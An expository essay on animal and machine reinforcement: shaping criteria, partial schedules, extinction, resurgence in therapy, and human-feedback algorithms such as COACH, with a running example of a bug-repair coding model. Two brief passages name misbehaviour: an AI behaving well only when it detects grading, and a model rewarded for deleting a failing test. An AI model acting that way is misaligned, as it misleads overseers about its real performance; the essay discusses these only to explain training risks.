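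The rats now did more work for each pellet. Most pressed faster than before, but seldom fast enough to make up for the longer runs, so they typically completed trials at about half the earlier rate and got less food per minute. Each session ended after 100 trials or 30 minutes, so a rat that finished all its trials in time took longer but lost no pellets. The rats also got enough food after each session to keep their weight steady. Longer runs still made food harder to get, but this mattered less than it would for an animal that had to find all its own food.

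The result was a problem for theories that predict behaviour from the overall rate of reward, which all imply that the runs should have stayed short. The rats apparently responded to the difference in reward between one run and another. A rat that repeated its usual run had about a one-in-three chance of food, while a run clearly closer to the target was certain to earn it. Once the rat's usual run had grown longer, only runs that were closer still had that advantage, and the usual run still had about a one-in-three chance.

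Galbicka and colleagues report that 29 of the 30 rats came to make runs near the target of 12 presses. Those 29 did not return to short runs, but some fell well short of 12 or were slow to get close. All but two rats averaged at least six presses per run for 25 consecutive blocks of 20 trials, and just over 70% averaged at least nine for that long within the first 50 sessions. The exception, Subject 56, reached about 12 presses per run after ten sessions, but its food rate fell sharply because it pressed only about a third faster than before. Its runs then became shorter, lengthened again, and finally returned to nearly their original length.

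Subject 50 had a different problem, which was that its behavior gave the rule very little variation to select from. When the rule began, this rat made almost nothing but single presses, and it continued that way for about 15 sessions while earning food at a high and steady rate. It then began to make longer runs and learned much as the others had. Across the group, rats whose runs varied more at the start tended to reach an average of six presses sooner, with a correlation of −0.51 among those that got there within 150 blocks. Early variation did not predict faster progress to the strictest standard.

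A percentile rule can also require too much effort. Some pigeons on a similar schedule stopped responding altogether once their average run became long. Even if a trainer keeps the approval rate constant, the learner may find the work too hard for the reward.

### What professional trainers advise

Trainers often raise the criterion once an animal is succeeding frequently. In *How to Raise Criteria in Shaping*, dog trainer Yablon (2024) reports two common guidelines: wait until the dog is earning 10 to 15 clicks a minute, or until it gives the current response on a high percentage of its chances. Yablon objects that neither guideline specifies how long to train at each level or explains why the dog should then do something more.

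The results from the rats support that objection. Subject 50 earned food at a high rate for weeks without making any progress, so frequent success doesn't by itself lead to the next step. The rats also learned while earning food on only a third of their trials, so their results don't suggest that a learner must succeed nearly every time before the criterion can rise. A dog that succeeded on a third of its attempts would need to make 30 to 45 attempts a minute to earn 10 to 15 clicks.

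But the experimenters had prepared the rats. They first gave food on every trial, then on half, then on a third, and kept it at a third for at least 15 sessions before introducing the percentile rule. A dog that is used to a treat every time may react badly to such a sudden drop. The trainers' guidelines suit a beginner better than an animal that has learned to keep working without a treat each time.

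Yablon suggests holding the criterion steady when the dog's behaviour has become too uniform, and rewarding responses a little above and a little below it until a better version appears. This fits what happened to Subject 50, and the students' experience with the computer games. Yablon also lists several ways to make a better version likelier:

- Deliver the treat where the dog will have to begin the next step to collect it. With repetition, the dog starts to make that movement before the click.
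- Change something small in the situation, for instance by kneeling instead of sitting.
- Teach the missing part separately. A dog that sits on its bed but never lies down there may never have had a treat for lying down, so the trainer can reward lying down anywhere for a few days and then go back to the bed.

Yablon also lists withholding the treat to get more variety, but warns that it can frustrate the dog, particularly if its behaviour has already become narrow or the trainer is waiting for too large a leap. She adds that the trainer may then reward the frustration along with the better response. The experiments confirm that withholding works, at least with responses the animal can already make. Among the rats' runs of 8 to 16 presses, those that earned no food often led to a longer run next, while those that earned food usually led to a shorter one. But withholding can't help a dog that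 never lies down in training, because the trainer has nothing to reward. Karen Pryor, who helped to popularise clicker training, also advised trainers to reward the current level only some of the time before raising the criterion, which thins the reward schedule.

Pryor also has a rule for lowering the criterion. It originally told trainers to relax old criteria when they introduced a new one, and a 2014 revision extended this to any change. *Recognizing New Criteria*, a column for clicker trainers, explains that trainers often don't notice that the task has changed. A dog that responds perfectly in one room may fail in another, when it has to share its trainer with a second dog, or even when the furniture has been rearranged. The column recommends expecting less from the dog in such cases, if possible before its behaviour gets worse.

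A percentile rule also lowers the criterion after such a change, but it reacts late. Suppose a new room lowers the scores of the learner from the earlier calculation by 10 points, which is one standard deviation. With m = 9 and w = 0.3, its chance of approval on the next attempt falls from 30% to about 7%. The chance then recovers over nine attempts, as scores from the new room replace the old ones. A trainer who knows that the room is new can prevent most of those failures by lowering the criterion in advance. The trainer can also tell whether a dog is doing worse because the room is new or because it has stopped trying, while the percentile rule lowers the criterion in both cases.

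### Applying the rule to people who judge AI work

In the bug-repair case, a reviewer has been approving every plausible plan. Under the percentile rule with m = 9 and w = 0.3, the reviewer would keep the model's last nine plans in order of quality and approve a new plan only if it was better than the seventh. That takes one comparison, and placing the new plan in the order takes at most three more. The reviewer only has to judge which of two plans is better, as people who supply preferences for human-feedback training already do, and never has to score a plan on a fixed scale.

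The plans have to be comparable, though. If the last nine were for simple bugs and the next is for a hard one, it may lose just because its bug is harder. A reward model doesn't automatically solve this. Only the differences between its scores matter, and if it was trained only on people's comparisons of answers to the same prompt, its scores for different prompts may not be on a common scale. The developers could compare each plan with the model's earlier plans for the same bug. Some methods of training language models already score each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

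Reliable ranking is harder. Gannon and colleagues measured how long a boy looked at the therapist, and when two observers timed the same attempts, their agreement averaged 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Reviewers can't measure the quality of a repair plan this directly. Suppose two reviewers score the same plans and their scores have a correlation of only 0.25. If both are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each one's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the quality they are both trying to judge. The plans each reviewer approves will then be, on average, only half as far above the model's usual quality as with perfect ranking. The model would still improve by learning from this approval, but more slowly.

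The approval rate wouldn't reveal the problem, because a reviewer who ranked plans at random or by length would also approve about 30% of them. Developers can detect random ranking by having two people rank the same plans independently, but two people who both prefer long plans will agree with each other. The rule would then train the model to write longer and longer plans, since each increase in length raises the criterion for the next. The experimenters kept the rats' runs from growing without limit by setting a target of 12 and no longer giving food for runs far beyond it. Reviewers could set a similar target for length, but not for quality they can't measure.

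The developers can check the ranking by counting how many repairs pass, as they could to compare precise plans with vague ones. If low-ranked plans do as well as high-ranked ones, the reviewers are either ranking the wrong thing or choosing between plans that are all good enough. In the second case, nearly all the plans will work, and the developers no longer need to rank them.

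## Approving less often, and stopping altogether

Raising the criterion ends approval only for the weaker versions of a step. A trainer who is satisfied with the step as it is can instead approve it less often, or stop approving it. Experimenters have studied both operations since the 1930s, mainly with rats and pigeons, and found that behaviour rewarded only some of the time often lasts longer once the rewards end. This result has shaped much of the advice given to trainers, many of whom concluded that they should reduce how often they reward anything they want an animal to keep doing. The result is well established, but experimenters can also eliminate or reverse it, and some well-known trainers have stopped giving the advice.

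### Ratio and interval schedules

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Under continuous reinforcement, every correct response earns one. All other schedules are partial, or intermittent. University of Central Florida's *Reinforcement Schedules* classifies them by whether the rule counts responses (ratio) or time (interval), and by whether that count or time is fixed or variable. For a dog that can sit as often as it likes, the four combinations work like this:

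| Schedule | Which sits earn a treat | Usual pattern of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every fourth sit | Fast, with a pause after each treat |
| Variable ratio | One in four on average, unpredictably | Fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | The first sit after each 30 seconds | Slow after a treat, then faster as the time runs out |
| Variable interval | The first sit after a wait that averages 30 seconds | Moderate and steady |

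A reviewer who approves every fifth good repair plan is using a ratio schedule, while one who approves the first good plan after each hour is using an interval schedule. Working faster brings more rewards on a ratio schedule but hardly any more on an interval schedule.

Skinner later recalled that he first rewarded rats intermittently because he was running out of food pellets, which he had to make by hand. Commercial trainers soon used partial schedules too. The University of Central Arkansas's *Schedules of Reinforcement* gives the example of the "Fire Chief Rabbit", which pulled a lever to "operate" a toy-sized fire truck and got a reward for only some pulls.

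A dog used to a treat for every response will probably give up if the trainer moves straight to one treat in eight, according to dog-training writer Eileen Anderson's *Continuous Reinforcement is Less Effective Compared to Intermittent Reinforcement* (Clean Run, 2017). The article argues the opposite of its title.

### Why occasional reward can make behaviour last

In the usual experiment, two groups of rats learn to run down an alley. One group finds food at the end of every run, and the other finds it on about half of the runs. The experimenter then stops providing food to either group. The rats that found food half the time typically keep running longer, which psychologists call the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

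The simplest explanation is that these rats take longer to detect the change. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives this explanation and adds that partial reinforcement slows initial learning. If a dog has always had a treat for sitting, a single sit without one is unusual. But if it has had treats at random for a quarter of its sits, ten sits in a row will go unrewarded by chance about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so the dog has little reason to behave differently until it has gone longer than that without a treat.

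Detection can't be the whole explanation, though. In separate experiments in 1962, Jenkins and Theios trained animals with partial reinforcement, then gave them a block of continuous reinforcement before stopping the rewards. These animals still persisted longer than those that had only ever had continuous reinforcement, although both groups had been rewarded every time just before the rewards stopped.

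The psychologist Abram Amsel thought the lasting difference came from frustration. A rat that expects food and finds none becomes frustrated, and Amsel had shown in 1952 that rats ran faster down a second alley when the first was empty. On a partial schedule, a rat comes to expect some frustration as it sets off, but it runs anyway and often finds food, so it learns to keep running while frustrated. A rat rewarded on every run never learns this, so frustration disrupts its running when the food ends.

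Another American psychologist, E. J. Capaldi, attributed the effect to memory. If a rat finds nothing on one run and food on the next, it is rewarded for running while it remembers finding nothing. That memory later becomes a cue to run. If so, the order of the runs should matter as well as the number of rewards. A rat whose three daily runs go food, nothing, food is rewarded while it still remembers the empty run. If the order is food, food, nothing, the rat has a whole day to forget the empty run before its next reward. Both orders give two rewards in three runs. In runway experiments, rats trained with the first order persisted longer, as Capaldi predicted. Experimenters also found the partial reinforcement effect after only a few training runs. Amsel's theory has trouble explaining this, since the rats had hardly had time to form a strong expectation of food.

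Capaldi's theory implies that when a trainer thins approval, the learner needs to experience runs of unrewarded responses that end in a reward, and that the length of those runs matters more than the overall percentage of responses rewarded. If the trainer never leaves two responses in a row unrewarded, the learner won't experience a gap longer than one response.

### Nevin's momentum equation, and a reversal within the same animal

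John Nevin, also an American psychologist, started from the opposite intuition, that generous reward makes behaviour stronger. He compared behaviour to a moving object. Its rate is like velocity, and its resistance to disruption is like mass, which grows with the rewards an animal has had in that situation. One version of his equation for extinction is

log₁₀(Bₜ / B₀) = −t(c + dr) / √r.

B₀ is the rate of responding before the rewards end, Bₜ is the rate after t sessions without them, and r is the number of rewards per hour during training. The constant c is the disruption from breaking the link between response and reward. The term dr is the extra disruption from the change in the situation. An animal that was eating 900 times an hour will notice this change more than one that was eating 25 times an hour. The top of the fraction is the total disruption, and the bottom is the mass that resists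 it.

The table uses c = 1 and d = 0.01, values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Rewards per hour in training | Calculation for two sessions | Share of responding left |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −2 × 1.25 / 5 = −0.50 | 32% |
| 100 | −2 × 2 / 10 = −0.40 | 40% |
| 900 | −2 × 10 / 30 = −0.67 | 22% |

Raising the rate from 25 to 100 rewards an hour makes the behaviour last longer once rewards stop, as the idea of mass suggests. Raising it further to 900 makes the behaviour stop sooner, because the sudden absence of food is so conspicuous. The equation can therefore fit both the partial reinforcement effect and its opposite, so it doesn't predict much without independent estimates of its constants. It does identify what makes the behaviour last longer and what makes it stop sooner.

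The choice of measure matters too. Nevin measured how far responding fell relative to its starting rate. An animal on a variable ratio often responds very fast to begin with, so it can make more responses than a slower animal after the rewards stop, even if both rates fall by the same proportion. Mowrer and Jones had already argued in 1945 that if a rat got food for every fourth press, its unit of behaviour was four presses. Their rats on thinner schedules made more presses after the food stopped, but fewer of these units.

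Experimenters can separate strength from surprise by giving the same animal both schedules. A rat gets food for every response when one signal is on, and for only some responses when another is on. The experimenter then stops the food under both signals. Pavlik and Carlton reported in 1965 that the usual effect reversed in rats tested this way, which persisted more under the signal for continuous reinforcement. Nevin, Mandell and Atak found a similar pattern in 1983 with pigeons on richer and poorer partial schedules. Pecking was more persistent under the signal for the richer schedule.

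A likely reason is that an animal that has experienced both schedules has already learned to carry on after a missed reward, and does so under both signals. That leaves the difference in strength, which favours the richer schedule. The reversal isn't universal. In 1999 Robert Rescorla found the ordinary partial reinforcement effect within individual pigeons pecking at lights that signalled food. The textbook rule therefore describes separate groups of animals, each on a single schedule, fairly reliably, but it is a poor guide to a dog, whose owner rewards it at many different rates every day.

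### Pryor's rule and why her school dropped it

Karen Pryor's advice to reward less often before raising the criterion dates from her 1984 book *Don't Shoot the Dog*. The third rule in her *Ten Laws of Shaping* specifies a variable schedule of rewards to prepare the animal for the change. An animal that has never missed a reward may change its behaviour at once or quit when the criterion rises, so trainers sometimes waited for two repetitions before rewarding, which Pryor called "two-fers".

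Her own school later removed the rule. According to Karen Pryor Clicker Training's *The 10 Laws of Shaping Revisited*, the rule contradicted the school's course for professional dog trainers, which already taught them to reward every instance of the step they were strengthening. Pryor agreed that the preparation was unnecessary, because shaping already provides it. An animal never dips its head exactly the same way twice, and the trainer sometimes clicks late or holds back to see whether something better comes. The animal soon learns to try again when it hears no click. She thought that also putting every step on a variable schedule would only slow the training down.

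Illis' *Schedules of Reinforcement* (2018) argues similarly against trainers who avoid continuous reinforcement because they fear the behaviour will collapse when rewards end. During shaping, only the best responses earn a reward, so the animal is already getting used to sometimes going unrewarded.

Neither argument rests on a comparison of animals trained with and without the extra step. The rats trained by Galbicka and colleagues learned well after gradual thinning, but no group skipped it. Pryor and Illis are right that a learner being shaped isn't on continuous reinforcement in the runway experiments' sense, because it gets a reward every time it meets the criterion but not every time it tries.

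In Karen Pryor Clicker Training's *Utility Ring Problems*, Pryor answered a question about a dog whose performance in advanced obedience competitions was deteriorating. She still thought variable reinforcement useful for raising criteria and for long tasks such as searches. But a competition routine is a chain of different behaviours, in which the cue for each one also rewards the one before, because it signals another chance to earn a reward. The trainer can reward the middle parts of the chain irregularly in practice, but the end has to earn a reward every time. For the bug-repair model, the equivalent would be to keep giving a reward of 1 for every working fix, while rewarding bug reproduction and planning less often.

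Anderson goes further and recommends rewarding a trained dog as close to every time as possible. She objects that resistance to extinction measures the wrong thing. In many laboratory experiments, the animal can respond whenever it likes, and every response counts. If a dog ignores a call for 90 seconds and then comes three times, a laboratory could record three responses, but the owner needed the dog to come straight away. People are also bad at randomizing rewards. An owner who tries to reward one sit in four from memory will tend to reward more often in the kitchen than in the den, and the dog will learn to sit in the kitchen.

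Her main objection concerns competition from other rewards. The American psychologist Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck either of two keys, which paid off at different rates on variable-interval schedules. The birds divided their pecks in about the same proportion as the rewards:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂).

This is the matching law. B₁ and B₂ are the amounts of each behaviour, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards each one earns. Suppose a dog gets 30 rewards an hour for staying near its owner and 10 equally good ones for sniffing around. The law predicts that staying near will make up 75% of its behaviour. If the owner cuts the treats to 10 an hour, that falls to 50%. Anderson concludes that the activity with the richer schedule wins. This slightly overstates the result, since Herrnstein's pigeons kept using both keys, but she is right that most laboratory extinction experiments left out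 competing rewards.

In his lecture slides, *Practices Of Operant Conditioning, or Animal Training*, Bob Bailey draws a different lesson from the same law. Like Anderson, he warns that a low rate of reinforcement makes an animal easier to distract, and that the trainer has to make the work worthwhile for it. But he adds that rewarding unwanted behaviour weakens the effect of rewarding wanted behaviour, and he applies this to shaping: "don't strengthen intermediate behavior unnecessarily!" He also cites Nevin's momentum, according to which the more often a trainer rewards any behaviour, the more extinction it takes to remove it. His records at Animal Behavior Enterprises, the company he ran with Marian Breland, showed that rewarding an unwanted response did more harm than failing to reward a wanted one.

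For approval of partial progress, Bailey's advice is more useful than either side of the dispute about variable schedules because it distinguishes early steps from the finished behaviour. A trainer can reward the finished behaviour generously forever, but every extra reward for a step that has to disappear later makes that step harder to remove. Rewarding the step less often would reduce this problem, and moving on sooner would reduce it more. Bailey did not rule out ratio schedules, but advised trainers to use them "with care".

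### Food after every click, or only some

Clicker trainers have a separate dispute about whether food should follow every click. When it doesn't, the animal still always hears the signal that it was right, but only sometimes eats. McConnell, an animal behaviourist who writes for dog owners, reports that the researcher Simon Gadbois argued to an audience of trainers for sometimes leaving the food out, because looking for a reward motivates learning better than consuming it does. He described an experiment in which cats always got a reward for touching one object and only occasionally for touching another, and touched the second one more. Click and Treat's *Every click gets a treat* adds that learning depends on variation, and that rewarding an animal every time teaches it to keep doing the same thing. Pryor, however, strongly advised giving food after every click.

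*Partial rewarding during clicker training does not improve naïve dogs’ learning speed* (Cimarelli, Schoesswender and colleagues, 2020) tested the two practices on 30 pet dogs new to clicker training. To pass, a dog had to put both front paws on a wooden board five times in a row. Half the dogs got food after every click, and the other half after 60% of clicks, with never two unrewarded clicks in a row. The trainer didn't know whether a click would bring food until after she had made it. Both groups got the same weight of sausage, so the dogs rewarded less often got slightly larger pieces.

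The dogs on 60% took a median of 32.5 clicks to learn the task, and the others took 39.5. Individual dogs took between 8 and 194, so the difference means little, and the statistical analysis found no effect. The result counts against the claim that omitting food speeds up learning, and also against the textbook claim that partial reward slows it, at least when a click marks every correct response. The researchers cite a similar result for rats, which learned as fast when food followed 17% of signals as when it followed all of them. But with only 15 dogs and this much variation, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

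They then tested the dogs' mood. The dogs had learned that a bowl in one position always held food and a bowl in another never did. After a final clicker session, the trainer sometimes put the bowl in between. Researchers read a slow approach to that bowl as a sign of pessimism, because the dog seems not to expect food. The dogs on 60% were slower to reach a bowl in the middle position, though they hadn't been slower in a warm-up before the session.

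This is weaker evidence than the word "pessimistic" in the paper's full title suggests. It comes from raw running times, with two trials per dog at the middle position. The researchers had planned to adjust the times for how fast each dog ran to the bowls it already knew, and on that measure the groups did not differ significantly. The trainer also had to check a list after each click in the 60% group, so those dogs may have been waiting longer for their food. An unpublished thesis with two dogs did find less accurate work and more signs of stress when food followed only half the clicks. These results give trainers a modest reason to keep giving food, and they don't demonstrate any benefit from leaving it out.

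The experiment didn't measure how long the dogs kept responding after the food stopped completely, so it provides no evidence about the partial reinforcement extinction effect. If Capaldi was right, the 60% schedule would have added little persistence, because the dogs never went without food on two trials in a row.

### Bursts, variation and disappointment

When rewards stop altogether, behaviour may first become faster or more forceful before it declines, as when someone presses the button of a broken lift again and again. This is called an extinction burst. Trainers once used it deliberately. They withheld a reward, waited for the frustrated animal to respond harder or faster, and rewarded that response. Pryor's school calls this "surfing" the burst and now advises against it, because extinction frustrates the animal, slows learning and can lead to aggression. Bailey considers it a technique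 for skilled trainers and unnecessary for shaping. His slides describe a chimpanzee that put its trainer in hospital in critical condition after punishment combined with long extinction trials, although the punishment may have contributed as much as the extinction.

Extinction does not usually cause a burst. Reviews of treatments for self-injury found bursts in 36% to 43% of cases in which therapists used extinction alone. When therapists also used another treatment, such as rewarding a better behaviour, one review found bursts in only 12% of cases. A trainer who withdraws approval from one response while offering it for another can therefore expect fewer bursts than one who only withdraws it.

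Extinction can make even a simple response more varied. In 1951 Joseph Antonitis had rats poke their noses into a long horizontal slot for food. Although any position earned food, the rats settled on a narrow part of the slot, and they spread out again when the food stopped. An extinguished response may also reappear after a break, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery, so one session without the behaviour doesn't show that it has gone.

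Cutting a reward can worsen performance even when the smaller reward would have been adequate from the start. In 1942 Leo Crespi trained rats to run for large amounts of food and then gave them much less. They soon ran more slowly than rats that had only ever had the small amount. This effect is called negative contrast, and it shows that an animal's response to a reward depends on what it had before. Trainers therefore have a reason not to start too generously. A dog used to a handful of treats for lying down may work worse for one small treat than a dog that has only ever had one.

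In the earlier studies that Cimarelli and colleagues discuss, partial reward affected animals emotionally only if they had first been on continuous reward. The dogs in their own study had heard just five clicks with guaranteed food before training began, so they had little experience of continuous reward to compare with partial reward. A test of dogs that switch from continuous to partial reward after weeks of training would be closer to what owners do, and might well show a larger effect.

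### When an old behaviour comes back

Resurgence is the return of an older, extinguished behaviour when its replacement earns less reward or none. In the laboratory, an experimenter first rewards a rat for pressing a lever, then stops and rewards it for pulling a chain instead, and finally stops rewarding the chain-pulling too. The rat goes back to pressing the lever, although pressing it hasn't been rewarded for some time.

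Therapists meet the same problem when treating children who hurt themselves or attack others. Suppose a child screams and hits because this has usually gotten them a tablet computer. In functional communication training, a therapist teaches the child to ask for the tablet by handing over a picture card, and stops giving the tablet for hitting. At first the card works every time. No parent can keep that up all day, so the therapist gradually makes the card work less often, and the hitting may then return.

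Briggs, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, reviewed the records of 25 such treatments to see how often this happened. The treatments involved 20 people, aged 2 to 19, most with an intellectual disability. Destructive behaviour returned at least once in 19 of the 25 treatments, and after 47 of the 111 steps in which the therapists cut the reward. Where it returned, its highest rate rose from an average of 0.13 of the level before treatment to 0.66. In eight of the 47 steps it reached or passed the original average. Every return was temporary, and nearly all the treatments reached their goal of at least four minutes at a time without reward. But trained therapists ran these treatments in a clinic, and a parent who gives in and hands over the tablet would be rewarding the hitting again.

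The count of 47 steps needs some caution because the researchers counted a return whenever any of the first three sessions after a cut had a higher rate than all of the last five before it. If a cut had no effect, and no two sessions had the same rate, the highest of the eight would still fall among the last three in 3 cases out of 8, or 37.5%. Ties between sessions with no destructive behaviour would lower that figure, perhaps by a lot. Without a comparison from periods when nothing changed, it is hard to know how much of the 42% is due to thinning. The steps in which the behaviour returned to its original level or beyond are more convincing, since ordinary fluctuation would seldom produce such a jump.

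Several theories treat resurgence as a choice between the old behaviour and the new one. Suppose, to simplify, that the old behaviour retains a value of 1 from when it was rewarded, that the new one has a value of 9, and that each gets a share of behaviour in proportion to its value. The old behaviour then gets 10%. If the therapist cuts the new one's value to 4, the old one's share rises to 20%, and if the therapist cuts it to 1, the share rises to 50%. Larger cuts should therefore cause disproportionately more resurgence.

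According to momentum theory, the strength of a behaviour depends on all the rewards received in a situation, whichever response earned them. If so, generous rewards for the picture card may also make hitting more persistent in that room. Briggs and colleagues mention two remedies that follow from this theory, rewarding the replacement less often and treating for longer before thinning begins. Both still needed testing when they wrote.

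### Small cuts, large cuts and a trial of the final schedule

The calculation above suggests thinning in small steps, and some evidence supports this. In animal experiments, resurgence grew exponentially with the size of the cut in reward. Shahan and Greer (2021) then examined ten treatments for destructive behaviour and found the same trend. For example, going from one minute without reward to eight brought back more of the old behaviour than going from one minute to two.

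However, thinning in small steps may only postpone challenging behaviour. In an early study of gradual thinning, challenging behaviour stayed low for most of the treatment, then rose when the final schedule began. A later comparison found that moving straight to the final schedule was faster, with less total challenging behaviour over most of the thinning phase. Abrupt changes also succeeded in another study, but two of its four participants never showed challenging behaviour, so their results provide little evidence about relapse.

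Strohmeier, Thuman and colleagues (2025), in *Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning*, examined a compromise in which the therapist tries the final schedule once and uses the result to plan the rest. The therapist and family first agree on a goal, such as eight minutes out of ten without reward. Once the child does well with very short gaps, the therapist runs one session at eight minutes and notes when challenging behaviour passes 20% of its original rate. If that happens after three and a half minutes, thinning continues from about there. If it never happens, the therapist can stay at eight minutes. In 10 of the 25 treatments that used this method, no further thinning was needed.

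The researchers compared these treatments with others from the same clinic that had used gradual steps:

| | Final schedule tried first | Gradual steps only |
|---|---|---|
| People and treatments | 24 people, 25 treatments | 9 people, 13 treatments |
| Old behaviour returned at least once | 15 (60%) | 9 (69%) |
| Final reduction in challenging behaviour of at least 80% | 20 (80%) | 12 (92%) |
| Longest period without reward at the end | 8 minutes or more in 16 treatments | 5 minutes at most, and less in 9 treatments |
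| Average number of sessions | 21 | 25 |

Families in the first group could usually manage much longer periods without giving the reward. The difference in resurgence is too small to count as an advantage, because one case fewer in the gradual group would have brought its figure down to 62%. The comparison does suggest that cuts of up to 89 percentage points in the time when reward was available did not lead to resurgence as often as the earlier work would predict. Strohmeier and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the size of a cut and the size of the resurgence in either group.

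Several features of the study limit even that conclusion. The researchers took the cases from old records and did not assign the children to a method at random. The two groups didn't have matching goals, so some families in the gradual group may have wanted only short periods without reward. The study left out any treatment that needed additional measures, such as other toys during the wait, and these could be the cases in which a method failed. Of 201 patients with a trial of the final schedule in their records, only 24 qualified. Eight of the nine people in the gradual group had also been in the clinic's previous study, so the two studies are not independent. The analysis of cut sizes included only treatments in which the old behaviour had returned, so it left out every large cut made for a child who never relapsed.

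A careful therapist could still reasonably try the final schedule early, in a safe room with staff ready. The trial takes one session and measures what this learner can tolerate, while a timetable of 15-second increases is based on a guess.

### Telling the learner when approval is available

All the treatments in the table used a multiple schedule, in which a signal shows the learner which of two schedules is in force. In this clinic the signal was a board with a green side and a red side. The picture card worked every time while it was on green and never while it was on red. The therapist thinned the schedule by making the red periods longer, but the card still worked every time during the green ones.

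The board removes much of the guesswork in an ordinary partial schedule. Without a signal, a child whose card works one time in four has good reason to keep offering it, and is refused three times for each success. With the board, the child can wait for green and is seldom refused. Children usually learn the difference, and in some studies they kept asking mainly during green even when the red periods abruptly became long. Strohmeier and colleagues suggest that a single long red period in the trial session may strengthen the signal and make later thinning easier, but they couldn't check this because they didn't record how often the children asked during red.

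A signal works by teaching the learner to stop when approval isn't available. That is the aim when a child asks for a tablet every few seconds, but it would be a serious defect if a skill has to continue without approval, or if an AI system learns to behave well only when it recognises that someone is grading it. A trainer who wants a dog to stay on its mat with or without treats should avoid any sign of whether treats are coming, such as putting on a treat pouch.

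### A skill to keep and a rival to keep down

The runway experiments, Nevin's equation and Crespi's rat experiments all concern a taught behaviour that may weaken when it is rewarded less. In the studies of children, the danger is that a behaviour the therapist has suppressed, which used to earn the same reward, will return. Findings about one danger don't apply to the other. Strohmeier and colleagues measured hitting and self-injury after each cut in reward, but not whether the children still asked properly, so their success with large cuts is no evidence that a newly learned skill would survive them.

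Most withdrawals of approval for partial progress resemble the first case. When the developers of the bug-repair model stop rewarding it for reproducing the bug, they need to know whether it still does so, and whether its repairs get worse if it doesn't. They would also face the second case if their training had rewarded a shortcut, such as deleting the failing test, before they fixed the checks and began to reward proper reproductions. The animal results can't show whether a model trained by gradient updates would return to the shortcut, because that depends on its update formula. But the developers can prepare for it as the therapists did, by recording how often the shortcut occurs before they change anything and continuing to count it after each cut.

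## What missing approval does to a machine learner

People who train a machine by hand judge the same action differently as the learner improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green ones. After every step, they rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50. Its labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

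The dog could not actually learn, because the researchers had programmed its three walks in advance. On the first two it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. On the third, every dog avoided the green squares but took a detour. The researchers compared how the groups rated the first step of that detour:

| The dog's first two walks | Average rating of the step | Median rating |
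|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Middling: the same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to approve of the step when it was an improvement and disapprove when it wasn't. Ratings after bad walks differed reliably from those after middling and good walks, which did not differ reliably from each other. Ratings varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of more than 20 points. The researchers had told participants beforehand how well their dog behaved, which probably made the comparison easier than in ordinary training.

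Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because the learner has improved or because they are tired. Fatigue can't easily explain why approval turned into disapproval within three short walks, but the experiment doesn't show how much it contributes to the decline in feedback in longer sessions. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a study in which researchers made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. The trainers then gave more feedback, so they were evidently not too tired to respond. But the agent also performed worse, so this is a poor way to keep trainers involved.

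Tapering feedback causes trouble for a program that needs a steady supply of it. One early example was Cobot, a chat-room agent that learned from users' rewards and punishments. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, its developers reported difficulties as the feedback dwindled.

### The advantage of a habit is close to zero

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles an action's advantage, which has the formula

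A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a now and follows its current policy afterwards. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows its current policy for this action too, so V(s) is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the learner chooses each action.

Suppose a coding model can either write a plan, which is worth 1, or skip it, which is worth 0. If the model plans with probability p, then V is p and the advantage of planning is 1 − p:

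| How often the model plans | Advantage of planning | Advantage of skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| 50% | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 90% | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| 99% | +0.01 | −0.99 |

Planning is worth as much in the last row as in the first. Its advantage shrinks because the model already plans nearly every time, which brings the average close to the value of planning. The higher average also increases the penalty for not planning. A trainer who follows the advantage therefore stops praising the model for planning but objects more and more strongly when it doesn't plan.

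The same formula can turn approval for partial progress into disapproval. Suppose having no plan is worth 0, a vague plan 0.4 and a precise plan 1. A vague plan then has an advantage of about +0.4 for a model that almost never plans, and about −0.6 for one that almost always plans precisely. The trainer doesn't have to schedule this change, but does need a good idea of what the learner usually does.

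The ratings of the virtual dog fit this only roughly. When the dog took the detour again after taking it twice, it was doing what it usually did, so the advantage of its step should have been about zero. Participants rated the step −18.3 on average. They seem to have compared the dog's behaviour with the route they wanted as well as with its past behaviour, and to have disapproved of its failure to improve.

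### Two algorithms that respond differently to faint praise

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, is an algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues designed for feedback of this kind. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. COACH puts the human trainer in place of the second part. After each action, it changes the policy's parameters by

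change = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s).

The number f is the trainer's feedback, and α sets the size of the changes. The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more likely. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, negative feedback in the opposite direction, and zero feedback leaves them unchanged. A trainer can therefore stop commenting on a good habit without weakening it.

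The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. Because people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, the program applied each piece of feedback to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with declining weight, to the actions before that. The robot learned five behaviours, including following a ball and backing away from it, in less than two minutes each. To teach it to approach a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. Throughout, the trainer stopped rewarding what the robot already did correctly and concentrated on the rest.

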